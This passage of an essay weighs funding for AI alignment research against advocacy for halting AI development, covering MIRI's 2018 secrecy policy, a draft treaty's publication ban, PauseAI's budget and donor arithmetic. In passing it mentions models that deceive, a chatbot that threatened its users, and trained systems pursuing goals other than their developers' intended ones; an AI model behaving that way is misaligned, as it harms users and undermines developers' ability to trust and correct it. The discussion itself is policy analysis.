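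In an experiment much closer to the frontier, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best raised the Opus model's alignment score to 65%. The released version, after all of Anthropic's own training, scored 72%. If the method holds up, it could save a developer a lot of work before each release. That is a safety benefit if the model was coming out anyway, but it may also bring the next release forward.

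Whether this research is acceptable therefore depends partly on whether there is a halt. During a halt, people could use existing models for alignment research without a larger one following a few months later, and $4 an hour would buy a lot of extra research. Without a halt, the companies building the next model would get the same help. This is an inference, since neither MIRI nor PauseAI appears to have said whether it would allow existing models to do alignment research during a halt.

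### The record of theory

The obvious objection to preferring theory is that it has produced little. Logical induction is ten years old, and developers do not use it to make models safer. People who work on existing models can at least point to systems that deceive less often than before.

In 2018, MIRI called its research "blue sky" work that most outsiders would consider "of academic interest but of no practical interest". The case for this research rested on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. The engineering-heavy programme MIRI was promoting at the time later failed, as Soares acknowledged in 2020. A MIRI employee has since explained that Soares and Yudkowsky thought the institute's research had produced results, but too slowly to matter before dangerous AI arrived.

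A halt would largely answer the objection that theory takes too long. A thirty-year research programme is a poor bet if superintelligence is five years away, but a much better one if governments have banned it for fifty years. Theory is also cheap, since its main expense is mathematicians' salaries. For a funder who expects no halt, the case for theory is weaker, and experiments on current models look like the better use of most of the money.

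MIRI also claims some successes that are easy to overlook. Its 2018 list includes early descriptions of corrigibility, new theories of how a rational agent should make decisions, and helping to establish that accidents with advanced AI are a serious risk. The last has had far more influence than any of the theorems, although it is not really a mathematical result.

*IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critique of the book, disputes the claim that alignment has progressed slowly and suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares are still thinking within a "MIRI paradigm". Part of this disagreement is about what counts as progress. Someone who wants a precise understanding of intelligence will see very little since 2018, while someone who looks at how models behave will see quite a lot. MIRI has given reasons to distrust behaviour as a measure, but its critics can fairly ask what it would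 accept instead.

Theory is hard for funders to evaluate because a reviewer can check a proof line by line and still not know whether the theorem has anything to do with real AI. Soares judged results by whether they left researchers less confused, which is hard for an outsider to verify and easy for researchers to believe about themselves. A funder could ask theorists to say in advance what they are confused about and what they would be able to state if they succeeded. Logical induction would have passed that test, since it let researchers define sensible probabilities for unproved statements, which they could not do before.

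Theoretical research may also advance AI capabilities. Soares notes that probability theory alone can't sort pictures of cats, yet it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Insights deep enough to help people align AI might eventually help them build more powerful AI, which is one reason MIRI decided in 2018 to stop publishing most of its results.

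## Restrictions on publishing results

Researchers may withhold results by choice, because a funder requires it or because the law forbids publication. MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its own work private, and its governance researchers proposed a legal ban in 2025. A condition on alignment funding would normally fall between the two, since it would bind only the people who accept the money.

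### MIRI's policy of silence

Research groups usually publish a result unless they have a reason not to. MIRI reversed this in 2018 with a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI was already nervous about publishing before then. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that it "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although the theory involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

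Nate Soares gave five reasons for the policy, and only two of them concern danger. For the other three, he thought that MIRI was in a hurry, that outsiders wouldn't get much from half-formed ideas, and that researchers would reach the important insights sooner if they did not have to write everything up and defend it to a wide audience. These three reasons would hold even if nothing MIRI discovered could help anyone build a more powerful AI.

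Soares compared MIRI's unfinished research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same ideas in three lines of mathematics, so most scientists could ignore the notebooks and wait for the equations. But Maxwell worked out the equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notebooks private, someone in his own laboratory would have had to work out the equations. MIRI was in effect betting that its own staff could both make the discoveries and find a simple way to express them.

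The other two reasons concern capabilities spillover. MIRI's researchers worried about it so much that they were reluctant to pursue some ideas. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues and decide whether it was dangerous only when somebody wanted to release it.

### How an idea can spill over

Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain the worry. Computers store most fractions only approximately, and small errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic tracks these errors by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. If a third is stored as the range 0.333 to 0.334, three thirds come out as 0.999 to 1.002, which shows the user how far off the answer might be. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventor could publish it without speeding up AI. If MIRI's alignment discoveries turned out to be like this,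 Soares wanted to spread them as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt them.

Soares worried that a theory of alignment might turn out to resemble probability theory, which helped people discover machine learning. He thought nobody could reliably tell in advance whether MIRI had found such a theory, because the consequences might take five or ten years to appear. He concluded that MIRI should be ready to delay publication for a very long time.

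The evidence that publishing alignment theory speeds up AI is mostly historical analogy. MIRI gave no example of its own theory doing so. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a clearer example of alignment research speeding up AI, but it was a working training method, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of publishing theorems.

A better argument for withholding results is that MIRI can publish a result later if it proves harmless but can't take back one that proves dangerous. That justifies some delay. A long delay is harder to justify because, as MIRI acknowledged, it leaves other people less time to build on the result and makes them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

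The danger of publishing theory also depends on how much time engineers have to exploit it. Soares reasoned that if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, new theory would hardly influence what companies built, so releasing it would do little harm. MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it came quickly. Now that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, this part of his argument supports more openness than it did in 2018, unless automated researchers can turn theory into working systems much faster than people can. A halt of several decades would make publication riskier again, because people would have plenty of time to find other uses for the theory.

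MIRI's evidence that secrecy helps people think is also fairly weak. When it set up retreats and rooms where everyone agreed to keep discussions private, researchers reported that they thought more freely and came up with a wider range of ideas. But they knew what the rooms were for, and may just have enjoyed working without an audience. The problem is probably real, though. A reader who commented on the policy recognised it from biosecurity, where people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent an attack in case they give somebody the idea.

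MIRI also made at least one exception. When Evan Hubinger joined after an internship with Paul Christiano at OpenAI, he and MIRI agreed that his research would stay public by default. He worked on inner alignment, the problem that a trained system may pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. He wanted to collaborate with the wider machine learning community, which is hard to do in secret, but he intended to review each result for possible harm before publishing it.

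The exception makes sense if spillover depends on the subject. Someone can reasonably publish work on aligning the systems companies already build while withholding new theories of intelligence. Anyone applying MIRI's condition to grants would therefore need to say which kinds of results it covers.

### What became of the hidden research

MIRI expected the policy to have serious drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers and to raise money. Outsiders would make slower progress without its insights, and it would get less criticism from them. Keeping secrets would also take time and strain relationships. MIRI planned to work on the recruiting problem, was "not presently very worried" about slowing other people down, and expected to bear the other drawbacks in full.

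The difficulty for donors soon became obvious. In 2018 Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's agent foundations work, predicted how much progress the institute would make in several areas during the year. He then scored the published results on the same scale, where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest and 3 modest. In its review of the year, MIRI reported the following scores:

| Research area | Predicted | Published results |
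|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How a reasoner models a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| How a reasoner can safely delegate to another | 2 | 1 |
| How to keep a system's parts from working against each other | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

MIRI warned against concluding from the scores alone that it had fallen short in three areas out of five. It had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected when he made the predictions, so the published work was a poor guide to the whole. It decided not to make predictions for 2019 because it could not tell how much it would disclose. Both decisions were sensible, but they left donors with very little to check.

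Donors had only MIRI's word that its newer, more engineering-heavy programme was making "steady and significant" progress, though much more slowly than MIRI wanted. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had largely failed. MIRI may have been sincere in the earlier report, since research often looks promising until it stops working. But a donor who gave money because of that report could not have asked an independent expert to look at the results first.

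It is harder to tell whether secrecy put donors off. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12% less than the year before, and the number of new donors fell by 27%. But it announced the policy only in November, and a cryptocurrency boom had made 2017 an unusually good year. MIRI also kept recruiting. It ran eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018, which let it get to know people without publishing anything, and one participant joined full time and four others became interns.

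MIRI had predicted that secrecy would significantly speed up its research overall. The programme's failure doesn't disprove this, because nobody knows how the programme would have gone in public, but it does weaken the case for keeping the work secret now. An explanation of why an approach failed is unlikely to help anyone build a more powerful AI, and it could save another group several years.

It is unclear whether MIRI has withdrawn the policy. Soares justified it partly by saying that MIRI's job was research, not outreach, but the institute now puts policy and communications first. MIRI still worries about spillover, however, and the draft treaty its staff wrote in 2025 would make it illegal to publish some AI research.

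### What outsiders lose

Readers raised some of the drawbacks in comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a post that shared the announcement on LessWrong. Ben Pace thought secrecy was a very bad strategy for building up a field of alignment researchers, although reasonable for a group that cared only about its own progress. Another reader pointed out that many of the people who would eventually make breakthroughs were not yet researchers, and that such people learn the subject and find out whether they are good at it by reading what researchers publish. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes online once it understood an area well enough to be confident the notes were safe, since dedicated readers would put up with the mess.

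That suggestion deals with the time it takes to write papers, which was one of Soares's main complaints. It doesn't help with ideas that might be dangerous, because MIRI thought it could take years to become confident about those.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Soares wrote that training a system to "optimize for X" may not produce one that optimizes for X internally. A reader objected that MIRI was using "optimize" both in the usual machine learning sense of finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and to describe an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. The reader thought these had little in common and that treating them alike was causing MIRI unnecessary confusion. MIRI might have had a good answer, but its research aimed to remove confusion, and it received this criticism only because it had published the sentence.

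Outsiders may also repeat work that MIRI has already done. One reader, who planned to write a dissertation on AI systems that limit their own impact, said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's insights. Soares accepted that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders on the new research and called this "a real cost", but he mainly suggested that they get in touch or join MIRI.

Duplication has some benefits. The reader who objected to "optimize" mentioned a NASA engineering practice in which three independent teams write software to the same specification and the finished system uses the majority result. The teams are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Similarly, if three alignment teams each have an independent 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

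NASA compares the three teams' answers. If each alignment team keeps its results to itself, a team that misses a flaw won't learn of it from the two that found it. The field then funds the same work three times and gets little of the protection that comparing answers provides.

MIRI wanted to be able to share a finding with particular groups, such as other closed safety teams, without releasing it to everyone. A funder could likewise appoint a few reviewers who promised to keep results confidential. The reviewers could tell donors whether the work was good and warn researchers who were about to repeat it. This would solve much of the problem, though the reviewers a secretive group trusts will often share its assumptions.

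If researchers found a complete solution to alignment, confidential review would not be enough. MIRI agreed that its findings would eventually have to reach the people who build AI. Governments would also need persuading before they ended a halt, and they could hardly rely on a method that only a few approved reviewers had seen.

### Silence as a condition of a grant

It is unclear whether any funder of alignment research requires its grantees to hold back results. When MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy in 2018, it also offered to fund, or help find funding for, "any deep, good, and truly new ideas in alignment", and mentioned no condition about publishing them. MIRI adopted the policy for itself, and it would be a stretch to infer that it wanted every grant to carry the same restriction.

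Under a reasonable version of such a term, grantees would show their results to a small panel before publication, and the panel could delay publication for a limited time. The panel could assess experimental methods fairly well by testing whether a method makes a model better at mathematics or cheaper to train, and could delay only the methods that do. There is no comparable test for theory, and if Soares is right, even the theorists can't predict what their results will lead to. The term would therefore be hardest to apply to the kind of research MIRI most wanted to do.

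Restrictions on publishing would also hurt grantees more than they hurt MIRI's employees. MIRI could offer its researchers a salary and colleagues who knew what they had achieved. A doctoral student who published nothing for three years might have little to show a future employer. Some good applicants would look for money elsewhere, and the funder would not learn their results.

Even a well-designed delay may achieve little if other people are close to the same result. Holding back a method for a year does not slow AI development by a year if a company would have found it in three months. Christiano defended his research on human feedback partly on these grounds. The case for withholding results is stronger when nobody else is likely to have the idea soon, but such ideas are probably rare.

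A funder might also misuse its power. Pause advocates worry about companies that can veto publication, and a charity with the same veto might suppress a result that made its earlier grants look foolish. A fixed maximum delay would prevent the worst abuses, as would requiring the panel to give its reasons in writing.

### The ban in MIRI's draft treaty

A legal ban would bind everyone, whoever paid for their research. Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes:

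- training methods that would make general-purpose AI systems significantly more capable, or dramatically cheaper to develop in terms of computation
- methods for training AI outside monitored facilities, for example by spreading the work over many small sites, and methods designed to evade the limits on computation
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

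Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities, and the draft encourages it.

An international body called the Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. "Controlled" research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Governments would have to stop everyone in their territory from carrying out "prohibited" research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or provide tools for it. The list of banned activities is long partly because people could divide a project between countries. A company in one country might hire a researcher in a second to operate chips in a third, and Scher and colleagues want each government to be clearly responsible for its own part.

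The ban on publishing applies only to prohibited research. Article VIII does not specify whether researchers could publish controlled work after the division reviewed it, which would be the most important question for many academics.

#### Alignment research under Article VIII

None of the draft treaty's fifteen articles exempts alignment research by name. Scher and colleagues clearly expect it to continue, since the staged plan in their appendix calls for using the halt to work on alignment and other problems. The treaty's technical body could also permit extra training for safety evaluations. But alignment research would be legal only if it stayed outside the restricted categories or the division classed it as controlled.

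Much alignment research would easily satisfy a ban on publishing results that make AI cheaper to train or significantly more capable. Neither a proof about corrigibility nor an explanation of why an existing chatbot threatened its users makes AI cheaper to train. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to classify. In 2017, an official would have had to decide whether a method that taught simulated robots from human judgements might one day make general-purpose systems significantly more capable.

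The division might also have had to look at MIRI's own 2018 programme. MIRI wanted a replacement for gradient descent that was just as widely applicable, though Soares said it was not meant to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency. Article VIII covers other approaches to AI as well as machine learning, and a successful replacement could have been a new route to very powerful systems. The division might have classed the research as controlled and then prohibited it once it began to succeed. This is an inference from the draft's wording, and its authors might disagree.

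Exempting alignment research by name would create a different problem, because companies could relabel capabilities research as alignment. It might be better to class borderline alignment research as controlled but presume that it will be approved. The draft already allows a similar presumption for some medium-sized training runs.

#### Nuclear secrets as a precedent

The closest legal precedent for the publication ban is American law on nuclear secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons or producing their fuel is "restricted data" as soon as it exists, and it stays restricted unless the authorities decide it is safe to publish. This is known as the "born secret" doctrine. A private company or citizen can create restricted data by accident, without having seen a government document.

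Whether the doctrine is constitutional is unsettled, because the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. The Court might have done so in 1979, after the magazine The Progressive planned to reveal the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case as moot. A ban on publishing AI algorithms could face the same free-speech challenge in American courts.

Article VIII is more permissive than the nuclear law in that research would be legal unless it fell into a restricted category, whereas nuclear information starts out secret, as MIRI's results did after 2018. But the article is also much stricter, because it would stop governments themselves from doing prohibited research. The United States kept building nuclear weapons while it kept nuclear information secret. The nuclear law is therefore a fairly good precedent for banning publication but a poor one for banning research.

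Scher and colleagues also cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, which is closer to a research ban. Biologists there agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. Another precedent that Scher and colleagues cite, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, is compulsory. It allows American agencies to forbid inventors to publish or even use their inventions, and the government has issued hundreds of such orders for patents related to cryptography.

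These examples show that governments can restrict research and publication, which is all Scher and colleagues use them to show, but not that a ban would stop AI from improving. Much of the relevant knowledge is already in private hands, and developing a new approach to AI might take only a few people with ordinary computers.

#### Enforcement and its effect on researchers

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency tell researchers what was restricted and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, track their employment and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Monitoring the company staff looks feasible, but extending this to conference attendees would be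 a much larger undertaking.

Some pause and halt advocates suggest that governments restrict funding and publication first, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This seems right, since a published paper is easy to find and few universities would support research that no journal could print. People who cared enough could still share results privately, but they would lose most of the readers who might have improved on their work.

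The penalties could discourage some of the alignment research that the treaty is supposed to protect. In 2018, MIRI's researchers avoided ideas that might help capabilities, even though nobody would have punished them for having one. Under the treaty they would also have to worry about breaking the law, and Scher and colleagues say the penalties "may need to be severe". A cautious theorist might avoid research near the legal boundary, where MIRI believed many of the deepest insights about alignment could be.

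The draft would require each country to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries, such as a cheaper way to train AI. But Article IX does not guarantee that people who report such a discovery won't be punished for making it. Theorists would probably be more willing to work near the boundary of restricted research if it did.

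## Whether the next dollar should go to alignment research or to stopping AI development

Suppose a mathematician with no ties to the AI industry asks for $200,000 to study corrigibility and agrees to show her results to a review panel before publishing them. Few pause or halt advocates would object to her work, but many would still turn her down because the same $200,000 could pay people to campaign for a halt. Even if they think the world is better off with her research, they would give it priority only if they thought nothing else the money could buy would do more good.

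The answer also depends on what other people are already funding. A donor might want the world to spend more on alignment research than on campaigning and still give to a campaign, because research already has plenty of money and the campaign is about to close. That donor is judging by how much good the next dollar would do, which economists call its marginal value.

### How MIRI's ranking changed

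MIRI's staff used to put research first. In an online exchange, probably in early 2023, a supporter of a moratorium urged MIRI to call for one publicly. A MIRI staff member replied that alignment was "far more important as a way to spend marginal resources today", though people should try both if they could find sane ways to do so. They argued that delaying advanced AI for decades was definitely very hard, while nobody knew how hard alignment was. They thought a ten-year delay might be easier than alignment, but that humanity had never managed a political task nearly as hard as enforcing a moratorium for 50 years or more.

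This was one person's comment, not a policy, but it shows how close the ranking was. Slightly more pessimism about alignment or hope about politics would reverse it. MIRI reported both within about a year, in its 2024 strategy update. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was nine years until human-level AI.

One reader predicted that the change would do net harm because MIRI would fail to gain political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. It is too early to judge the prediction about political influence. The prediction about research looks doubtful so far, at least in terms of funding, since the largest funder of technical safety research more than tripled its grants between 2024 and 2025.

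MIRI's budget has changed much less than its priorities. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. In December 2025 it was running its first fundraiser in six years. The target was $6 million, and a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match the first $1.6 million. MIRI wanted $16 million in reserve, enough for two years of expenses, and expected to have $10 million.

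For 2026, MIRI's median projection was about $8 million:

| Purpose | Projected spending |
|---|---|
| Outreach, including communications | $3.2 million |
| Operations | $2.6 million |
| Research, including most governance work | $2.3 million |

The communications team had about seven full-time staff, counting Soares and Yudkowsky, and MIRI planned to hire more. The $2.3 million for research also covers most of the work on treaties and verification, so alignment gets only part of it. MIRI still pays for some alignment research, since the appeal mentions "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", but it was clearly not asking donors for money to expand that work.

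MIRI offered donors some evidence that outreach works. Millions of people had watched interviews with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and members of Congress had told MIRI that the book influenced their thinking. MIRI admitted that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and that nobody yet knew how much action the conversations would lead to.

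A reader of the appeal asked for a list of past projects with their costs and results. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, counted the agent foundations work and the book as clear successes, and a large research push around 2020 as a good bet that produced essentially nothing. The employee could not offer analogies to help an outsider judge future projects, because MIRI intended to try things it had never done. The employee added that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less.

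That answer is frank, but it makes MIRI's claim about marginal value hard to check. Donors can see that MIRI now ranks outreach above alignment research, but not how much another $1 million of outreach would achieve, which MIRI doesn't claim to know either.

### PauseAI's case for building a movement

PauseAI goes further than MIRI in comparing itself with other uses of the money. Maxime Fournes says that, as far as he can tell, PauseAI is the best value for money for anyone trying to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. This implies that it is a better use of money than alignment research, although da Rui and Fournes describe PauseAI as a complement to experts and policy groups and do not criticise research.

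They argue that politicians who already believe in the danger lack a reason to act on it. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. Another briefing wouldn't have helped her much, but letters from voters might have, because they would have reduced the political risk of doing what she already thought was right.

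Da Rui and Fournes think an international pause needs five things:

- a public demand that politicians can see
- agreement among experts and other influential people that pausing is responsible
- enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive
- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use
- an organisation able to turn a sudden event, such as an AI disaster, into political action

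PauseAI says it can help with public demand, political will and the response to events. It leaves the rest mostly to policy groups such as MIRI and to well-known scientists. The value of giving PauseAI the next dollar therefore depends partly on what those groups and scientists do. A mass movement would be much less useful without a workable treaty to demand, and a finished treaty would be much less useful if no politician dared to support it.

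PauseAI's small budget, about $600,000 in total since 2023, is central to its appeal to donors. In mid-2026 the group said its money would run out in October and described three levels of annual funding. With $300,000 it could keep its executive team and hold two conferences a year. About $1 million would also pay for directors of operations, policy and fundraising, two more regional organisers and new chapters in Asia. About $3.5 million would fund five regional organisers, senior public affairs staff and the group's first paid campaigns.

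Those levels suggest that the first $300,000 is worth the most per dollar, since without it there may be no organisation to expand. A small budget doesn't prove that more money would do much good, because donors may have overlooked the group or may have considered it and been unimpressed. PauseAI has better evidence that it could use more money, which is that about 200 people apply to volunteer every month, more than the federation as a whole can take in. More staff could presumably put more of them to work.

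Their effect on policy is harder to show. PauseAI can point to thousands of emails to representatives, eight members of the European Parliament at its conference, and more than 40 briefings for members of the German parliament. The closest thing to a policy result is a suggestion by Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU's AI law, that the law's code of practice might restrict development beyond certain capability thresholds. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would build a large and effective movement within two years, but he treats whether it would be decisive as a separate question. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, did not need a strong popular constituency, but they argue that the incentives to continue are much stronger for AI, which seems right.

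Growth could also pull the movement away from its purpose. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the appeal, estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. PauseAI lists "crowding out" among its possible failures, meaning it might absorb money that would do more good elsewhere. It admits that this is hard to observe and says it tries to attract donors who would not otherwise give to AI safety. If it succeeds, some of its budget is money that alignment research would not have received.

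In late 2024, Elmore (2024) said in *AMA* that PauseAI US had received nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and could pay for its work only until the end of the year. A commenter on *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) called donations to the group "net-negative", fearing that it would do things that backfired, and preferred giving to PauseAI or, ideally, somewhere else. That is one person's opinion, but a clumsy campaign can make later campaigns harder, so the next dollar can do harm whether it goes to advocacy or research.

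### What donors and governments spend on each

Published figures cover only parts of the field, and people calculate them in different ways:

| What the money pays for | Amount | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants | Over $140 million in 2025 | The funder's grant total |
| UK AISI's Alignment Project | £27 million in all | Pledges from government, charities and companies |
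| MIRI's outreach | $3.2 million in 2026 | Budget projection |
| PauseAI | About $200,000 a year | Its total since 2023, divided by three |
| The largest AI safety lobbying group in the US | $310,000 in 2025 | Federal lobbying only |
| The AI industry's lobbying in the US | Over $100 million in 2025 | Federal lobbying only |

Coefficient Giving alone spends about 700 times as much on technical safety as PauseAI spends on everything. The overall ratio of research to advocacy spending is much smaller, because MIRI and several other groups also campaign. It is also uncertain, because the table leaves out whatever AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The industry's lobbying figure is only loosely comparable, because companies lobby about many things besides safety.

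Counting grants is no easier than counting dollars. A would-be adviser to donors found only three grants that appeared to be for policy among the 158 that Coefficient Giving had listed for its AI programme in 2025. A reader named five more, each worth over $1 million. The adviser conceded that searching for the word "policy" was not a very robust method, but she was mainly looking for groups that can lobby without limit, and as far as she could tell, none of the five recipients could.

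The research figure does not show that research has run out of good projects. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and one of its staff reported that the impact per dollar "stayed about the same". If the funder is right about its own grants, research was still a good use of money after that increase. The shortage seems to have been of people who can judge proposals. Coefficient Giving had three on its technical team in November 2025. Another dollar given to such a funder may go unspent for a while, but a donor who can recognise good research could avoid the delay by funding it directly.

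### Where Anthropic's money is likely to go

The balance of funding between research and advocacy may soon change a great deal. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's early 2026 valuation of $380 billion, those pledges were worth about $38 billion. They are not legally binding, and their value will change with the share price. Other employees have also promised shares.

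Many people expect money from Anthropic donors to favour technical research. David Manheim, commenting on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), wrote that a sale of Anthropic shares to the public might help fund interpretability but probably wouldn't help anyone who thinks a pause is good. The obvious reason is that a pause would probably lower the value of Anthropic employees' shares. Employees may also sincerely believe in the company's approach to safety, since they chose to work there.

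Existing institutions could strengthen the pattern. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* explains that Coefficient Giving, which began as a way to give away Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, has reorganised into funds that other donors can join. A new donor with no time to study the field could give to its AI fund and so follow its current priorities, which lean heavily toward research.

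The would-be adviser concluded that individual donors should stop giving to AI safety research and support political advocacy instead. Her argument depends on American tax law. A charity registered under section 501(c)(3) can do only limited lobbying, but its donors can deduct their gifts. A group registered under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. Most foundations find it difficult to fund 501(c)(4) groups, whereas individuals can do so freely.

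A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity gets no deduction for the first $25,000, which is 0.5% of income. The other $975,000 saves $341,250 in federal tax at 35%, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. The donor could give that amount to a lobbying group instead at the same personal cost. To make the switch worthwhile, the group would have to do about 1.5 times as much good with each dollar (1,000,000 ÷ 658,750). State taxes would raise that ratio for some donors.

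This comparison is less useful than it looks to a donor who wants a pause or halt. MIRI is a 501(c)(3) charity, and a reader pointed out that PauseAI US is too, so a gift to either has no tax disadvantage compared with a gift to research. Some of the lobbying groups the adviser recommended also have goals very different from a halt. For example, the priorities of the Center for AI Safety's political arm include keeping America's advantage over China in AI chips. "Advocacy" is as broad a term as "alignment", so a donor who moves money from research to advocacy may get no closer to stopping AI development.

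Some money from AI companies reaches political advocacy, but Anthropic's gift to Public First Action supports regulating AI development while it continues. Anthropic gave the group, which supports AI regulation, $20 million. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* reported that an opposing political committee planned to spend $125 million in a year. That headline is misleading, because the terms of the gift bar its use to influence elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Anthropic describes the gift as a way to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate", and in the same announcement supports tighter export controls to keep America ahead.

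Employees also donate their own money. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found 162 political donations from OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety. Anthropic's employees had given more. Some of these people may want much stronger limits on AI than their employers do. It is therefore too simple to forecast that all Anthropic-linked money will go to research, though little of it seems likely to go to PauseAI.

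The expected AI wealth may not go to AI safety at all. *Live models and dashboards of anticipated AI wealth* (2026), which tracks giving from this wealth, reported in September that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $60 million to AI forecasting for small farmers in Asia and East Africa. It also warns that commitments can include credits and technical support, and are not the same as cash paid. Donors who stopped funding research now because they expected Anthropic's employees to pay for it could leave a funding gap if the money came late or went elsewhere. People in this field have wrongly counted on promised money before. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX promised large sums for AI safety, some left their jobs to start new projects, and the money disappeared within months.

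### A worked example

Simple arithmetic can show what two donors disagree about when one prefers research and the other advocacy. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a long halt. With a halt, researchers have a 60% chance of solving alignment before superintelligence arrives. Without one, their chance is 10%. The overall chance of success is then:

(5% × 60%) + (95% × 10%) = 12.5%

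Suppose a donor has $10 million. Spending it on advocacy would raise the chance of a halt from 5% to 5.1%. If a halt improves the odds by 50 percentage points, the gain is 0.1% of 50, or 0.05 points. Spending it on research would raise the chance of solving alignment by 0.02 points whether or not there is a halt, so on these numbers advocacy is two and a half times as good.

Changing any one of these assumptions can reverse the ranking:

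| Assumption changed | Gain from advocacy | Gain from research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 points | 0.02 points |
| Advocacy raises the chance of a halt by only 0.03 points | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| A halt raises the chance of solving alignment only to 20% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Research raises the chance of success by 0.06 points | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The third row covers people who are very optimistic about politics but still prefer research, because they doubt that researchers would use the extra time well.

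The ranking also changes as advocacy receives more money. If each further $10 million of advocacy does half as much good as the one before, the gains are 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125 points, so the first $20 million should go to advocacy and the next $10 million to research. Two donors with the same beliefs could therefore give to different causes because one gave later.

Capabilities spillover counts against research in the same way. If the grant also brought superintelligence closer, and so reduced the chance of success without a halt by a little over 0.02 points, its whole benefit would be gone. The example leaves out the value of the years a halt gives people alive now, and counting that value would favour advocacy.

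The donor Michael Dickens built a more elaborate model in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*. In his model, a donation to alignment research matters only if total funding would otherwise fall just short of what a solution costs, much as a vote matters only if it breaks a tie. His median guesses were that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. He was very unsure of both numbers, so there is some chance that they are close enough for one more donation to make the difference.

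Dickens estimated that policy work does about three times as much good per dollar as research. The ratio rose above 1,000 with somewhat more pessimistic assumptions, and fell below one if researchers had close to an even chance of solving alignment without government help. He says that he chose policy before building the model, and that if the two had disagreed he would have changed the model, or changed his beliefs if he could find no reasonable way to change the model. The threefold figure is therefore best read as a statement of what he already believed. The range is more informative because it shows how much the answer depends on one's optimism about research. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens reports that his priorities had mostly not changed and that he aims to increase the chance of a global ban on superintelligence that lasts until someone proves it safe.

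### The call to stop safety research

Some people think that technical safety research makes catastrophe more likely. If they are right, past funding for it did harm, and the next dollar would too. Their two main reasons are that the research can also advance AI capabilities and that it can make AI development seem legitimate. One critic of Anthropic's influence fears that its employees' donations will pay for many researchers whose work persuades politicians and the public that the industry has safety under control, while the companies continue to pursue superintelligence.

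A halt advocate who argued in 2024 for an international ban thought alignment researchers as a group had so far mainly brought advanced AI closer, partly by giving companies an excuse to compete. But he still wanted some people to do the research, because nobody could rule out a string of breakthroughs and every other option also looked poor. Projects differ greatly in how much they risk bringing advanced AI closer, so his complaint is a stronger argument for choosing grants carefully than for making none.

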